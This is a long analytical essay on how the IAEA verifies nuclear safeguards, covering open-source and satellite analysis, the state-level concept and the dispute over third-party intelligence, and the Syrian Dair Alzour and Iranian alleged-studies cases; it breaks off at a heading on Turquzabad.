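A separate team, the State Factor Analysis Section, collects open-source information for the safeguards department from scientific papers, news, government records, trade databases and social media. Its software, the Open Source Information System (OSIS), continuously searches websites and downloads material that may be relevant. An analyst reviews each item, labels it and adds notes. Useful items go into a central library and the file on the state concerned, and the section emails a selection to staff every working day.

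Scientific papers may reveal what a state's researchers can do before any plant exists. Analysts find them mainly by keyword search, so they can miss a paper that describes the same process in other terms or in another language. National programmes have helped by supporting regional collection centres for East Asia and the Middle East. The agency has also tried software that ranks new documents by likely relevance and assigns them to a stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. Parada and colleagues report that this work led to interest in measuring how similar papers are, which could help analysts notice a new line of research or the same research in two cooperating countries.

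Trade and procurement data partly fill a gap in the additional protocol, whose equipment lists omit dual-use goods. In its 2022 plan the IAEA also wanted to monitor the world trade in phosphates, because phosphate rock often contains uranium that a chemical plant can extract. Customs records use broad product categories, so a vacuum pump for a centrifuge plant may appear under the same heading as one for a food factory. A single import rarely proves much, but a series of purchases that together would equip one stage of enrichment is stronger evidence, especially if the buyer has declared no such work and an image shows a new building at the delivery address.

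Many police and intelligence services grade reports on two scales, one for the source's past reliability and one for how likely the item is to be true. The agency's public accounts of its open-source work do not mention such a scale. They describe a process in which software collects an item, a safeguards analyst validates it and someone with the right expertise judges whether it matters. Expert judgement suits technical papers, where the main question is often whether the chemistry makes sense. But it is harder for outsiders to examine, because an accused state cannot see whether the agency considered an item solid or doubtful, or whether five press articles all trace back to the same anonymous official.

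Forgery is a growing problem for both teams. Parada and colleagues warn that a state could use AI to fake satellite images, to hide its own activity or incriminate a rival. They cite an older case in which a Swedish agency hid a government headquarters in aerial photographs by pasting trees and fields over it. The IAEA gets some protection from buying images directly from the satellite operator and comparing images of the same place from two competing companies. Social media posts and leaked photographs lack these safeguards.

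### Software and unknown error rates

IAEA analysts traditionally looked at every part of every image, including the land around the target, where they sometimes found related activity that nobody had asked about. Lafitte and colleagues expected the volume of images to end this "eyes-on every pixel" practice and thought the agency would need a new system to keep making such chance discoveries. They foresaw software selecting the most promising images and marking unusual changes, with analysts concentrating on those.

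By mid-2025 the agency had adopted parts of this approach. Analysts could stream images and select them directly from a supplier's online catalogue. The IAEA also reported progress in using machine learning to collect and process information, with an analyst validating what the software found, and it was sending staff more automatic alerts. The agency also uses deep learning to review footage from its own cameras inside nuclear plants. It had authorised that software at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. Reviewing this footage is easier because the cameras don't move and the agency knows what normal operation looks like.

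In the same period the safeguards department introduced a chatbot based on a large language model. It runs offline on the agency's own computers, so confidential data do not leave the building. The IAEA describes it as a tool for internal processes and administrative support, and does not mention using it to assess states. Parada and colleagues point out that a language model can produce convincing false statements. They suggest reducing this risk by having the system first retrieve relevant passages from the open-source library and give them to the model with the question. An analyst can then see which documents an answer is based on.

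The agency's plans for 2026 include a programme called SGAi, which is to find uses for AI across the safeguards department and set rules for it. Another, SGLake, is to bring data from separate systems onto one secure platform. The IAEA also wants to process documents in many languages on a network with no internet connection, and to teach more of its staff how AI works.

The IAEA has not published how often its analysts or software are wrong. Its 2025 report credits new tools for open-source work with gains in efficiency and effectiveness, but it gives no rate of false alarms or missed activities for them or for satellite imagery. The report has more detail on the reliability of other parts of safeguards. It puts the availability of cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring equipment above 99.9 per cent, and it describes regular exercises that compare the results of different laboratories.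 The agency could test imagery analysts in a similar way, by giving them unlabelled pictures of plants that its inspectors know well. Some researchers have begun to rate what imagery can detect. *Applying Safeguards to Floating Nuclear Power Plants via Commercial Satellite Imagery* (2025) does this for activities such as fuel loading and refuelling, using three types of image available to the agency. Such ratings estimate how visible an activity should be, but they don't measure how often analysts notice it.

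Error rates matter because undeclared nuclear sites are rare. Suppose software screens 10,000 pairs of images, of which ten contain a change that matters. If it catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it produces nine correct alerts and about 500 false ones. Analysts would have to dismiss more than 50 false alerts for each correct one, and they would not see the tenth change. Developers would struggle to improve on these figures because few secret nuclear plants have been found, which leaves few examples for training the software.

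## The state-level concept and the dispute over third-party information

By the late 1990s the IAEA knew more about each state than it could use under its inspection rules, which set the work at a plant according to the type of plant. The secretariat began to replace these rules with a separate plan for each state, based on everything it knew, including what other governments told it. It called this practice the state-level concept. Russia challenged it in 2012, and member states spent the next two years arguing over how far to trust the secretariat with outside information.

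### From fixed criteria to a plan for each state

From the late 1980s, inspectors followed the Safeguards Criteria, internal rules for how often to visit each type of facility and what to do there. The rules were based on the assumption that any state might already have everything else it needed to make a bomb. Reactors of the same type therefore got much the same inspections in every country with the same kind of agreement, and countries with more plants got more inspections.

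The criteria were easy to apply evenly, but they listed tasks without specifying what each task should detect. According to the IAEA itself, inspectors came to focus on completing the list. The agency's workload was also growing faster than its budget. In the five years to 2014, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards rose by 14 per cent, and the number of facilities and other locations rose by 136.

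The secretariat started with states for which it had drawn the "broader conclusion", meaning that it had found no sign of diversion or of hidden nuclear work anywhere in the country. Spent fuel is less worrying in a state that has no secret plant to extract the plutonium. Rockwood gives the example of a power reactor running on low-enriched uranium, where the agency could cut inspections from four a year to one. The secretariat introduced the first plan for a whole state in 2001, said in 2010 it would extend the practice to all states, and had 53 such plans by 2014.

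### How the agency would plan for an imaginary state

Take an imaginary state with a uranium conversion plant, a research reactor and a power reactor that runs on imported fuel. It has an additional protocol, and the agency has drawn the broader conclusion. The state evaluation group begins with acquisition path analysis, a technical assessment of the routes by which the state could obtain weapons-usable material and how long each would take. The group does not ask whether the government wants a bomb, and it leaves out the work of turning the material into one. It might find these paths:

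- divert spent fuel from the power reactor and extract the plutonium in a hidden reprocessing plant;
- divert uranium from the conversion plant, make it into targets in a hidden workshop, irradiate them in the research reactor and extract the plutonium in a hidden plant;
- divert uranium from the conversion plant and enrich it in a hidden centrifuge plant.

The group then estimates how long each path would take. In the procedure the IAEA completed in 2024, a path is near term if it takes two years or less, medium term if it takes between two and five, and long term if it takes five or more. If the state's chemists have experience with spent fuel but nobody there has built a centrifuge, the group might estimate 18 months for the plutonium paths and six years for the enrichment path. Each path gets a coverage goal, which sets how much effort the agency puts into detecting it. Short paths and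 those involving the most sensitive materials or processes get the highest goals.

Next, the group turns each step on a path into a technical objective, meaning something the agency should be able to detect, and gives each objective a performance target. The agency's instructions for setting targets are internal, so the percentages below, which apply to the path through the research reactor, are invented.

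| Step | Technical objective | Possible measures | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove uranium from the conversion plant | Detect the diversion | Audits and inspections | 50% |
| Make targets in a hidden workshop | Detect the undeclared manufacture | Open sources, complementary access | 10% |
| Irradiate the targets in the research reactor | Detect misuse of the reactor | Unannounced inspections, cameras | 50% |
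| Extract the plutonium | Detect undeclared reprocessing | Environmental samples at research institutes, review of the state's research | 30% |

The agency needs to catch only one of the steps. If the chances are independent of each other, then:

chance of detecting the path = 1 − (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 84%

If the goal were 90 per cent, the group could reach it by raising the target at the reactor from 50 to 70 per cent. Doubling the chance of finding the workshop would bring the total only to 86 per cent. More visits to the reactor would probably also be easier to arrange than a better search for a workshop that could be anywhere. Better detection of reprocessing would help on both plutonium paths, and the agency gives priority to objectives that cover several paths. The real chance is probably lower than calculated, because a state that hides one step well is likely to hide the others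 well too.

Finally, the group chooses the measures and how often to use them. One inspection can serve several objectives. Managers and a departmental committee review the plan, the head of the safeguards department approves it, and the agency consults the state about the in-field measures. Because this state has the broader conclusion, the agency does not have to pursue every objective on every path each year. For states without it, the secretariat said in 2013 and 2014 that it would pursue them all, and that the old criteria would remain the main basis for inspections at declared sites.

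A report from another government could change this plan if the group believed it, even if the report was false. If the agency was told that the state had been trying to buy centrifuge parts, the group might cut its estimate for the enrichment path from six years to four. The coverage goal would then probably rise, and the conversion plant might get more inspections.

### The six state-specific factors

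The agency also considers six features of each state. They are set out in the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013):

1. the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn about the state;
2. the state's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities;
3. the technical capabilities of the national or regional system that keeps account of nuclear material;
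4. the agency's ability to use certain measures there, such as remote monitoring;
5. the nature and scope of cooperation between the state and the agency;
6. the agency's experience of carrying out safeguards there.

The secretariat describes all six factors as objective and says it does not use them to grade states. Many of the details are matters of record, such as whether a report arrived late or an inspector got a visa, but others are open to dispute. The sixth factor includes the number of unresolved anomalies, and the agency decides when an anomaly is resolved. The fifth includes how responsive a state is to the agency's questions. If a state refuses to discuss documents because it says they are forged, the agency could count the refusal as poor cooperation.

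### Russia's case

Rockwood found Russia's challenge surprising. As a nuclear-weapon state, Russia has no comprehensive safeguards agreement, and it had supported the earlier reforms. She attributes the distrust of 2012 partly to a feeling that the secretariat had not been open enough and partly to political quarrels unrelated to safeguards. The General Conference asked for an explanation. The Director General, Yukiya Amano, replied in August 2013 with an 11-page report, which raised more questions. After six technical meetings with member states, he issued a supplementary document of more than 60 pages in August 2014.

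Russia was still not satisfied. At an IAEA symposium in Vienna that October, Grigory Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, praised the old criteria because they set inspections in advance by the amount of material and the type of facility, regardless of a country's politics. He argued that if the secretariat could tailor inspections to each state, governments might use safeguards to punish some countries and reward the loyalty of others.

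Berdennikov accepted that the agency may use all relevant information, but not that this gave it a "blank check". His main objection was that the 2014 document had no mechanism to guarantee that third-party information was accurate and genuine. The secretariat alone chose what to use, and member states had to trust its choice. Interested parties spread false allegations to put pressure on a state, and he warned that these could bear on "issues of war and peace".

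Berdennikov also feared that intelligence services would use the IAEA to check their own leads, and said that some might wish to turn the safeguards department "into their branch". A service with an unconfirmed report about a building could pass it to the agency and wait for inspectors to ask for a visit. If the result became known, the service would learn whether its source was right.

As a remedy, he wanted the secretariat to disclose the origin of any information that did not come from its own inspections and to defend that information's credibility in an open discussion at the Board. He also wanted it to use third-party information, whether to plan inspections or to draw conclusions, only if the supplier had provided it officially and openly. An accused state would have the right to defend itself publicly.

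Berdennikov also wanted to prevent an "endless quest" for hidden activities in states without an additional protocol. Under his proposal, the secretariat would first ask the state for an explanation and, if the answer did not satisfy it, take the matter to the Board. He also wanted a complete list of what counts under each state-specific factor. He called the fifth and sixth factors subjective and thought the second so vague that almost anything could count as a related capability.

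He gave no example of a forgery that had misled the agency, and mentioned only the history of "nuclear dossiers" on various states. But the mistaken tips about Iraq had shown that the risk was real.

### What other states wanted

Member states had already debated Russia's proposals in a General Conference committee on 24 September, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2015). Belarus supported them as a starting point. Argentina said it still had technical and legal concerns and that the Russian text might help. Egypt found the secretariat's promise of further "dialogue" too vague.

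Brazil wanted the conference to list the secretariat's assurances in its resolution. One was a promise that states would not have to provide information beyond their existing legal obligations. Another defined safeguards-relevant information as information relevant to a state's safeguards agreement, which would have limited what the secretariat could consider. Brazil also wanted the Board to consider the results as the concept developed. Its proposals were mainly about keeping the secretariat within the agreements that states had signed, and they did not mention forged intelligence. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt had no additional protocol, so they had reason to worry that the agency might use the new concept to get what would otherwise require one.

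In one dispute over wording, Russia proposed that nuclear material accountancy should be "the primary basis for drawing conclusions". Australia objected, and Canada suggested limiting the phrase to conclusions about the diversion of declared material. A senior safeguards official preferred Canada's version. Russia's wording would have made the audit of declared material the main basis even for judging whether a state had hidden plants, which such an audit can rarely reveal.

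### The secretariat's reply and Rockwood's legal argument

In its 2014 document the IAEA promised that the concept would not create new rights or obligations for states or the agency, or change how the agency interpreted existing ones. On outside information, it pointed to its specialists' checks on each item and its practice of going to the state first. It also described how the evaluation group's report is reviewed. A division checks the report and the division's director clears it. A departmental committee then examines it, and a section in the office of the department's head checks its quality.

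Such reviews should catch an analyst's mistake or an unsupported inference. But the reviewers all work in the safeguards department, and neither the accused state nor the Board takes part. The reviews therefore address fears of carelessness better than they address Russia's complaint that member states had to take the secretariat's judgement on trust.

A few states went further and denied that a comprehensive agreement lets the agency check whether a declaration is complete. Rockwood cited paragraph 2 of the model agreement in reply, which gives the agency "the right and the obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful use. When governments negotiated the text in 1970 and 1971, they rejected a proposal to confine inspections to the material a state had reported.

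The Board's decisions in the early 1990s supported the same reading. Opponents replied that those decisions concerned particular countries, or were only a chairman's summary of a discussion. Rockwood countered that all comprehensive agreements have the same substance, and that the Board had used such summaries even to deal with noncompliance by Iraq and Romania. Some states also asked why anyone needed an additional protocol if the agency already had this authority. She answered that the authority comes from the agreement, while the protocol provides better tools for using it.

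Others would have let the agency follow up signs of hidden work but not look for such signs. Rockwood recalled Blix's story of a person who looks for a lost key under a street lamp because it is easier to look there.

Rockwood had handled these legal questions for the IAEA until 2013, so she was defending a position she had helped develop. Even so, the proposal the negotiators rejected is strong evidence for her reading. But her argument does not answer Berdennikov's main objection. He agreed that the agency could use all relevant information, and its right to consider a document does not establish that the document is genuine.

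### What a disclosure rule would do

The rule Russia had proposed in the committee was milder than the one in Berdennikov's speech. It covered only states that had no additional protocol and had failed to cooperate. If the secretariat concluded that such a state had undeclared activities, it would have to describe its information to the Board and be ready to defend it there. The United States said the proposal went beyond what the Board had discussed. Sweden feared that new text would polarise the debate further.

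The milder rule resembles what the agency did in 1993, when it showed the governors the American images of Yongbyon before they demanded access. The rule would make it harder for the Board to act against a state on evidence that the governors had not seen. The state could also point out errors, such as a letter from an office that did not exist at the time. The secretariat could not base its case on material that a supplier refused to let it show, but it could still use that material to decide where to look for its own evidence.

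Berdennikov's stricter rule would bar even that use. The source who led inspectors to Iraq's weapons documents in 1991 could hardly have come forward openly while still in the country. A public tip would also have alerted officials, who could then have moved the papers.

Governments would also share less. Some would not want to reveal what their satellites can see or whom they have recruited, and companies might stop reporting suspicious orders if the Board would be discussing their customers. A country with good satellites might be able to release a blurred image, but one whose only evidence was an official's word would have to expose that official or keep quiet. The rule would have little effect on commercial images and published papers, because the agency can usually disclose where they came from.

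Disclosure would not reliably stop forgeries either. A government can hand over a false document openly. Debate at the Board might expose contradictions, but governors are diplomats and may judge a document partly by who supplied it. An intelligence service could still use the agency to test its leads, since it would learn as much from an open tip as from a secret one.

The case for disclosing third-party information depends on how the secretariat uses it. The source of a tip matters much less if inspectors follow it to a building where their own samples show undeclared uranium. But a finding that rests on a document is sound only if the document is genuine, so the accused state has a strong claim to see it. The IAEA's file on Iran's past weapons work, which drew heavily on documents from foreign intelligence, became the main test of this problem.

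### The 2014 compromise and the revised procedure

Talks on the resolution ran until midnight on 25 September 2014 and continued the next day, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Seventh Meeting* (2015). The General Conference then adopted a text by consensus. Berdennikov welcomed a paragraph that required the secretariat to consult closely with each state over its plan and to get the state's agreement on practical arrangements for any new measures in the field. The secretariat also had to keep the Board informed of progress and focus first on updating the 53 existing plans. States thus gained more say over how inspectors would work in their territory. Russia did not get its disclosure rule, which Berdennikov was still asking for a month later.

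In 2019 the secretariat began a project to make its path analysis more consistent. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia, Brazil and the United States, and from the European Commission helped it define a model hidden facility, with standard times for processing enough material for a weapon. The experts also specified the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build and run such a plant. By mid-2025 the IAEA had used the new method for 45 states, all of which had the broader conclusion. The expected number of visits and other field activities stayed the same or fell in almost all of them and rose slightly in a few.

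This partly answers the charge of subjectivity. Two groups with the same facts about a state's industry should now reach similar estimates, which makes the second factor less vague than when Berdennikov criticised it. The IAEA calls the results reproducible, but a state cannot repeat the calculation without the internal standards. The group's judgement also still matters near the boundaries, because a path estimated at 23 months instead of 25 counts as near term and may get a higher coverage goal.

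The small effect on inspections is mildly reassuring, though these 45 states were the least likely to quarrel with the agency. The standard method also does not protect against false information. If a group concludes from a forged purchase order that a state has mastered centrifuges, the method will give that state a shorter path, just as it would if the order were real. The agency is now adapting the procedure for states without the broader conclusion, including those with no additional protocol, where it has fewer ways to check such a document independently.

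## Syria's destroyed reactor site at Dair Alzour

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a building near the Euphrates at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria, and Syria then buried the remains. American officials said the building had been a secret nuclear reactor, and in 2008 the IAEA had to assess intelligence about it. Syria's comprehensive safeguards agreement would have required it to declare a reactor, but Syria had no additional protocol.

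### The strike and the single visit

Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018. The claim that the building was a reactor first came out through leaks from Israeli and American officials, according to NTI, a US nuclear security organisation. At a public briefing on 24 April 2008, US intelligence officials said that North Korea had helped to build the reactor and that it had been close to operating (Malvisi 2026, *What the IAEA's latest findings reveal about Assad's secret nuclear program*).

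The agency received the allegation that month. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008), it asked on 2 May to visit Dair Alzour and three other places that some member states had linked to it. Syria agreed only to Dair Alzour. Inspectors spent one day there, on 23 June 2008. They could enter every building still standing and take samples, but Syria gave them no documents. Satellite images of the other three places showed landscaping and the removal of large containers soon after the agency had asked to see them. The agency acknowledged that this activity might have had nothing to do with Dair Alzour.

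Syria put off a second visit in July, and in August said that everything depended on the sample results. It still refused after receiving them. It argued that all four places were military and non-nuclear, so it owed the agency no more information. The agency replied, as it had to North Korea in 1993, that a comprehensive agreement has no exemption for military sites, and offered arrangements to protect Syria's secrets.

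### The uranium particles

The samples contained a significant number of particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said Israel's missiles must have carried them. It also pointed out that one sample had only three particles and that four others taken within 30 metres had none.

The agency could test Syria's missile explanation because depleted uranium, which some munitions contain, has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. A senior UN official quoted by the Arms Control Association said laboratories had found "not one single depleted uranium particle". In February 2009, the IAEA said Syria's explanation had a low probability of being correct because the particles' isotopes, chemistry and shape did not match those of uranium munitions (IAEA 2009). It had also planned to ask Israel what was in the missiles, but by 2011 Israel had provided no further information.

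The particles suggested nuclear work of some kind and made Syria's account harder to believe, but they were not direct evidence of a reactor either. According to the original allegation, nobody had yet brought nuclear material into the building, and the agency could not determine the particles' source.

### How the agency reached "very likely"

Yukiya Amano, by then Director General, gave the Board a full assessment in May 2011 (IAEA, 2011). His staff compared the site with the alleged reactor and with Syria's description of a missile facility whose river pumps served a civilian water treatment plant. The alleged reactor was a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated type producing 25 megawatts of heat, like North Korea's at Yongbyon.

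Analysts first examined the building's exterior. Commercial satellite images showed that construction started between 26 April and 4 August 2001 and continued until August 2007. The analysts measured the building, allowed for the considerable part below ground, and found its dimensions comparable to those of the Yongbyon reactor. This similarity is weak evidence by itself, since many industrial buildings are large and box-shaped.

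The IAEA relied mainly on images of the interior that two member states had taken shortly after the strike, when the damage had exposed the inside. It identified a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield, shielding for heat exchangers and a pond for spent fuel. It also bought a radar image, which agreed with the governments' images as far as its resolution allowed. The first sharp commercial images it could obtain dated from 24 October, seven weeks after the raid, and showed large-scale clearing and levelling. Mohamed ElBaradei, Director General in 2008, called the lack of earlier images "regrettable and indeed baffling", as quoted in Scoop's *UN Nuclear Inspector Calls On Syria, Israel To Fully Cooperate*.

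The US had also released photographs said to show the reactor vessel before the strike. From these photographs and other information, the agency estimated that the core had 843 fuel channels and 79 access ports. These precise figures are no more reliable than the photographs, which the agency described only as "not inconsistent" with its own measurements.

The cooling water gave the agency its best independent argument. A reactor of this size needs a lot of it. If river water warms by 10 °C as it passes through, the flow needed to carry off 25 megawatts is roughly:

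25,000 kW ÷ (4.2 kJ per kg per °C × 10 °C) ≈ 600 kg per second

Inspectors saw the river pumps in June 2008 and judged their capacity adequate for a 25-megawatt reactor, which is far more than a missile store needs. Syria said the pumps supplied the treatment plant, about five kilometres to the east. But before the strike, the pumping system had no connection to that plant. It had the pipes to supply the bombed building, and another pipe ran from the building back to the river, downstream of the pumps. After the strike, Syria removed parts of the return pipe and laid a new pipe to the treatment plant. The inspectors also saw all the river pumps running, which undercut Syria's claim that the area had too little electricity for a reactor.

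Procurement records contributed less to the IAEA's assessment of the building. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy commission bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at stopping radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. After the strike, the commission stopped the remaining deliveries. The IAEA said only that it could not exclude a nuclear purpose, and it kept the barite separate from its main grounds for calling the building a reactor.

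Amano concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. He did not express that likelihood as a percentage. According to a footnote, absolute proof of compliance or noncompliance is impossible and the agency has to draw reasonable inferences.

### Which evidence the agency gathered itself

| Part of the argument | The agency's own evidence | Evidence from member states |
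|---|---|---|
| Size and shape | Commercial images, 2001–2007 | A photograph suggesting that Syria had added walls and roofing as a disguise |
| Interior | One radar image of limited resolution | Images from just after the strike, photographs of the vessel |
| Cooling water | Inspectors' observations, satellite images | Possibly some of the images |
| Nuclear material | Samples from June 2008 | None |
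| Clearing of the site | Commercial images from 24 October 2007 | Images of Syria recovering equipment before then |
| North Korean help, three related places | Images of the three places, too little for an assessment | The allegation itself, further images |

Without the governments' images, the agency would still have known that the building was the right size for a reactor and had a suitable water supply, that the soil contained processed uranium, and that Syria had levelled the site within weeks of the bombing. This was ample reason to demand access, but probably not enough to identify the building as a reactor.

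Bias was also a risk, because the agency knew what kind of reactor to look for before its analysts began. The water pipes are a good check on this, since Syria's explanation implied a different layout from the one in the images. Syria could also have challenged the interpretation, but in November 2009 the agency reported that Syria had declined its offer to discuss the imagery (IAEA, 2009).

### The Board's vote and the complaint about late intelligence

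On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in noncompliance and reported it to the Security Council. Seventeen states voted in favour and six against (Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Pakistan, Russia and Venezuela). Eleven abstained and Mongolia was absent, according to Solar Daily's *IAEA reports Syria to UN over nuke allegations*. The resolution passed with votes from fewer than half the Board's 35 members, as the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011) noted.

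The resolution, which the IAEA (2011) also published under the same title, cites the "very likely" conclusion in its preamble, but its finding refers to "Syria's undeclared construction of a nuclear reactor" without qualification. The breach the Board named existed only if the building had been a reactor, whereas in 1993 the Board could find North Korea in noncompliance for refusing access, whatever the suspect buildings contained.

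Several non-aligned states argued that "very likely" was too weak for a finding of noncompliance. Hibbs (2011) writes in *The IAEA and Syria* that the agency had told them in May that its safeguards experts were virtually certain, and that cautious lawyers had added "very likely". He thinks these states no longer trusted the secretariat's technical judgement, and their ambassadors mostly described the abstentions as a vote of no confidence in Amano and IAEA safeguards. The Jerusalem Post reported that other sceptics said whatever had happened at Dair Alzour was over and threatened nobody. Hibbs attributes Russia's vote to its anger over NATO's intervention in Libya and its good relations with the Syrian government. Russia and China were opposed, so the Security Council was not going to act.

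Washington had wanted Amano to request a special inspection, but he had not. If Syria had refused one, the Board could have acted on the refusal, and the argument over "very likely" would have mattered less.

Another part of Amano's report counts against the charge that the secretariat was biased against Syria. Inspectors had found unexplained uranium at a small declared research reactor near Damascus, and Syria's first explanations had failed when the agency tested them. Syria then gave a new account and let inspectors take samples at a plant in Homs. The results were consistent with that account, and Amano returned the matter to routine safeguards.

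Both directors general complained about the governments that had known of Dair Alzour before the strike. In November 2008 ElBaradei wrote that the "unilateral use of force" and the late information had "severely hampered" the agency. Amano repeated the complaint in 2011, and the Board noted it in its resolution. An earlier tip might not have got inspectors into the building, since Syria could have refused. But even a tip the day after the raid would have given the agency a chance to order its own images before Syria cleared the site.

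### What inspectors found from 2024 to 2026

The case made little progress until 2024, when inspectors took samples at the three related locations. The Arms Control Association (2025) reported that one location had a significant number of processed natural uranium particles. Some of the particles were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel. By the time these results reached the Board in September 2025, Bashar al-Assad's government had fallen, and the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, had promised the agency unrestricted access.

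The largest discovery came from a site that was not on the agency's list. Israel and the United States had been watching the site, which they called "Site 99". Israeli officials said Assad's government had stored material from the reactor project there. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Israel bombed the site's entrances soon after Assad fell, and that the two governments then discussed the site for more than a year. When American officials raised it with the new Syrian authorities, they said they had not known about the material. Syria declared the site to the IAEA on 17 July 2026. A joint statement quoted by Nuclear Engineering International (2026) says that Syria acted "on its own initiative", which is hard to reconcile with Axios's account. If Axios is right, governments had again withheld important intelligence from the agency for a long time.

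*Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that inspectors had to tear down walls in August to reach the material. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026), citing the agency's confidential report of 1 September, says that 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste. A US official had told Axios that the store included yellowcake, a powder made from ore. The intelligence had correctly identified the location, but it was apparently wrong about the form of the uranium.

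Syrian excavation at Dair Alzour uncovered cooling infrastructure that the IAEA called consistent with a reactor's. The agency confirmed its earlier view of the reactor type and established that Syria had also failed to declare a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store. On 9 September 2026 the Board agreed by consensus that Syria was no longer in noncompliance. *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) says the agency's new report still described the building as "very likely" a reactor, but *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) says the report confirmed that it was a reactor under construction. The second account fits better with the agency's list of facilities Syria should have declared, which includes the reactor.

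These findings confirm the main point of the 2011 judgement. The fuel is the strongest evidence because it is physical and doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a photograph. It also makes a local source for the uranium particles far more plausible than Israeli missiles. The new government may be glad to expose its predecessor, but it could hardly have faked 55 tonnes of reactor fuel. The excavated cooling system supports the agency's interpretation of the pumps and pipes.

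Other parts of the original allegation remain less certain. The agency now links one of the three related places to "planned reprocessing activities", according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security, a US group that studies proliferation, said the report still did not show the full extent of the reprocessing project or of North Korea's help. Two days before the Board closed the case, Zappei and Colborne (2026) reported in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* that Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, had said nobody had asked him to investigate the North Korean connection further.

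## Iran's past weapons work and evidence from foreign intelligence

The IAEA's case about Iran's past weapons work began with documents, many of them supplied by foreign governments, whereas its case against Syria concerned one building that analysts could measure in photographs. For years inspectors had little physical evidence to test the documents against. They found some in 2019 and 2020, when they detected processed uranium in samples from three places that Iran had never declared.

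### From Natanz to the "alleged studies"

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The Natanz site was an underground uranium enrichment plant, and the one at Arak was for making heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2011) dates the agency's concerns about Iran to these public reports.

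It is debatable whether Iran broke its safeguards agreement by not declaring Natanz earlier. A commentary published by PBS (2011) argued that Iran had to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and that its president had announced Natanz in time, in February 2003. But the rule did not excuse Iran's experiments with undeclared nuclear material, which inspectors had confirmed by 2004 and which dated back to about 1980. Iran had converted and enriched uranium and separated some plutonium at undeclared sites. The Board's resolution of 24 September 2005, which the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) takes as a starting point, found Iran in noncompliance. The agency had learned where to look from a public tip, but the finding was based on inspections and Iran's own admissions.

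The next body of information was much harder to check. In 2005 the agency learned of a collection of documents held by one member state, which it has not named. The collection ran to more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings, and described three lines of work:

- making "green salt", or uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate step towards enrichment or uranium metal;
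- testing high explosives and developing fast detonators;
- redesigning the payload chamber of the Shahab 3 missile.

The agency called this material the "alleged studies". Each project might have had an innocent purpose on its own, so it mattered whether they were connected. In May 2008 the agency could not demonstrate to Iran that the uranium project was connected to the missile project. The agency later saw further documents that linked them.

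Agency officials presented the material to Iran between February and May 2008. Iran replied with a 117-page assessment that confirmed some names, places and organisations but called the documents forged, mostly because of flaws in their form and format. The confirmed names are only weak evidence that the documents are authentic, since a competent forger would have used real ones.

### How the agency tested the documents

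In November 2011 Amano gave the Board an annex setting out what the agency knew and where the information came from. Besides the alleged studies, the annex drew on information from more than ten other member states, including procurement, travel and financial records. The agency also used published papers, satellite images, inspection results and interviews with people who had taken part. Its staff had met several times with the state that supplied the alleged studies to question it about its forensic tests and underlying sources.

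The agency tested the information mainly for consistency. It found that the technical content, the people and organisations involved, and the dates agreed across its sources, and it judged the information "overall, credible". The information indicated that Iran had worked on a nuclear explosive under a structured programme until officials halted it in late 2003, and that some activities might have continued afterwards. The agency admitted that it knew less about this later period.

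Agreement between documents does not prove that they describe a real programme, because documents from a single forger would also agree. Ten governments may also amount to fewer than ten independent sources if some were passing on what an ally had told them. The agency described its sources as independent, but it did not name the states, so outsiders cannot check.

Some of the technical claims were better supported than others. The documents described exploding bridgewire detonators, which can fire almost simultaneously, as an implosion bomb requires. Iran itself told the agency that it had developed such detonators and fired two or three of them within about a microsecond of each other. Two Iranian researchers had presented papers on the subject in 2005. The dispute was therefore about the purpose of the work, which Iran said was for civil and conventional military uses. The agency accepted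 that a few such uses exist, but noted that Iran had never explained why it needed the detonators.

The evidence was more mixed on a system for setting off an explosive charge over its whole surface at once. A member state said Iran had access to the design. The agency confirmed that the design existed and which country it came from, and nuclear-weapon states said that some bombs use it. None of this showed that Iran had the design. Stronger evidence concerned a foreign expert who, according to a member state, had spent much of his career on this technology in his own country's weapons programme. The agency established through three separate routes, including the expert himself, that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. His stated job was to help Iran make tiny diamonds with explosives.

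The state that reported the design also said that Iran had used it in a large test near Marivan in 2003. The design's dimensions matched those of the missile payload in the alleged studies. The match is strong evidence only if the two sets of documents have separate origins.

In a rebuttal archived by the website Iran Watch as *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims*, Iran argued that Farsi texts, seals and letterheads do not prove that a document came from an Iranian organisation, and that nobody had shown any use of nuclear material. The agency had itself reported in 2008 that it had not detected any use of nuclear material in connection with the alleged studies. In December 2015, after Iran and six powers had reached a nuclear deal, the Board received a final assessment and closed its consideration of the matter.

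### Turquzabad, from tip to unanswered question

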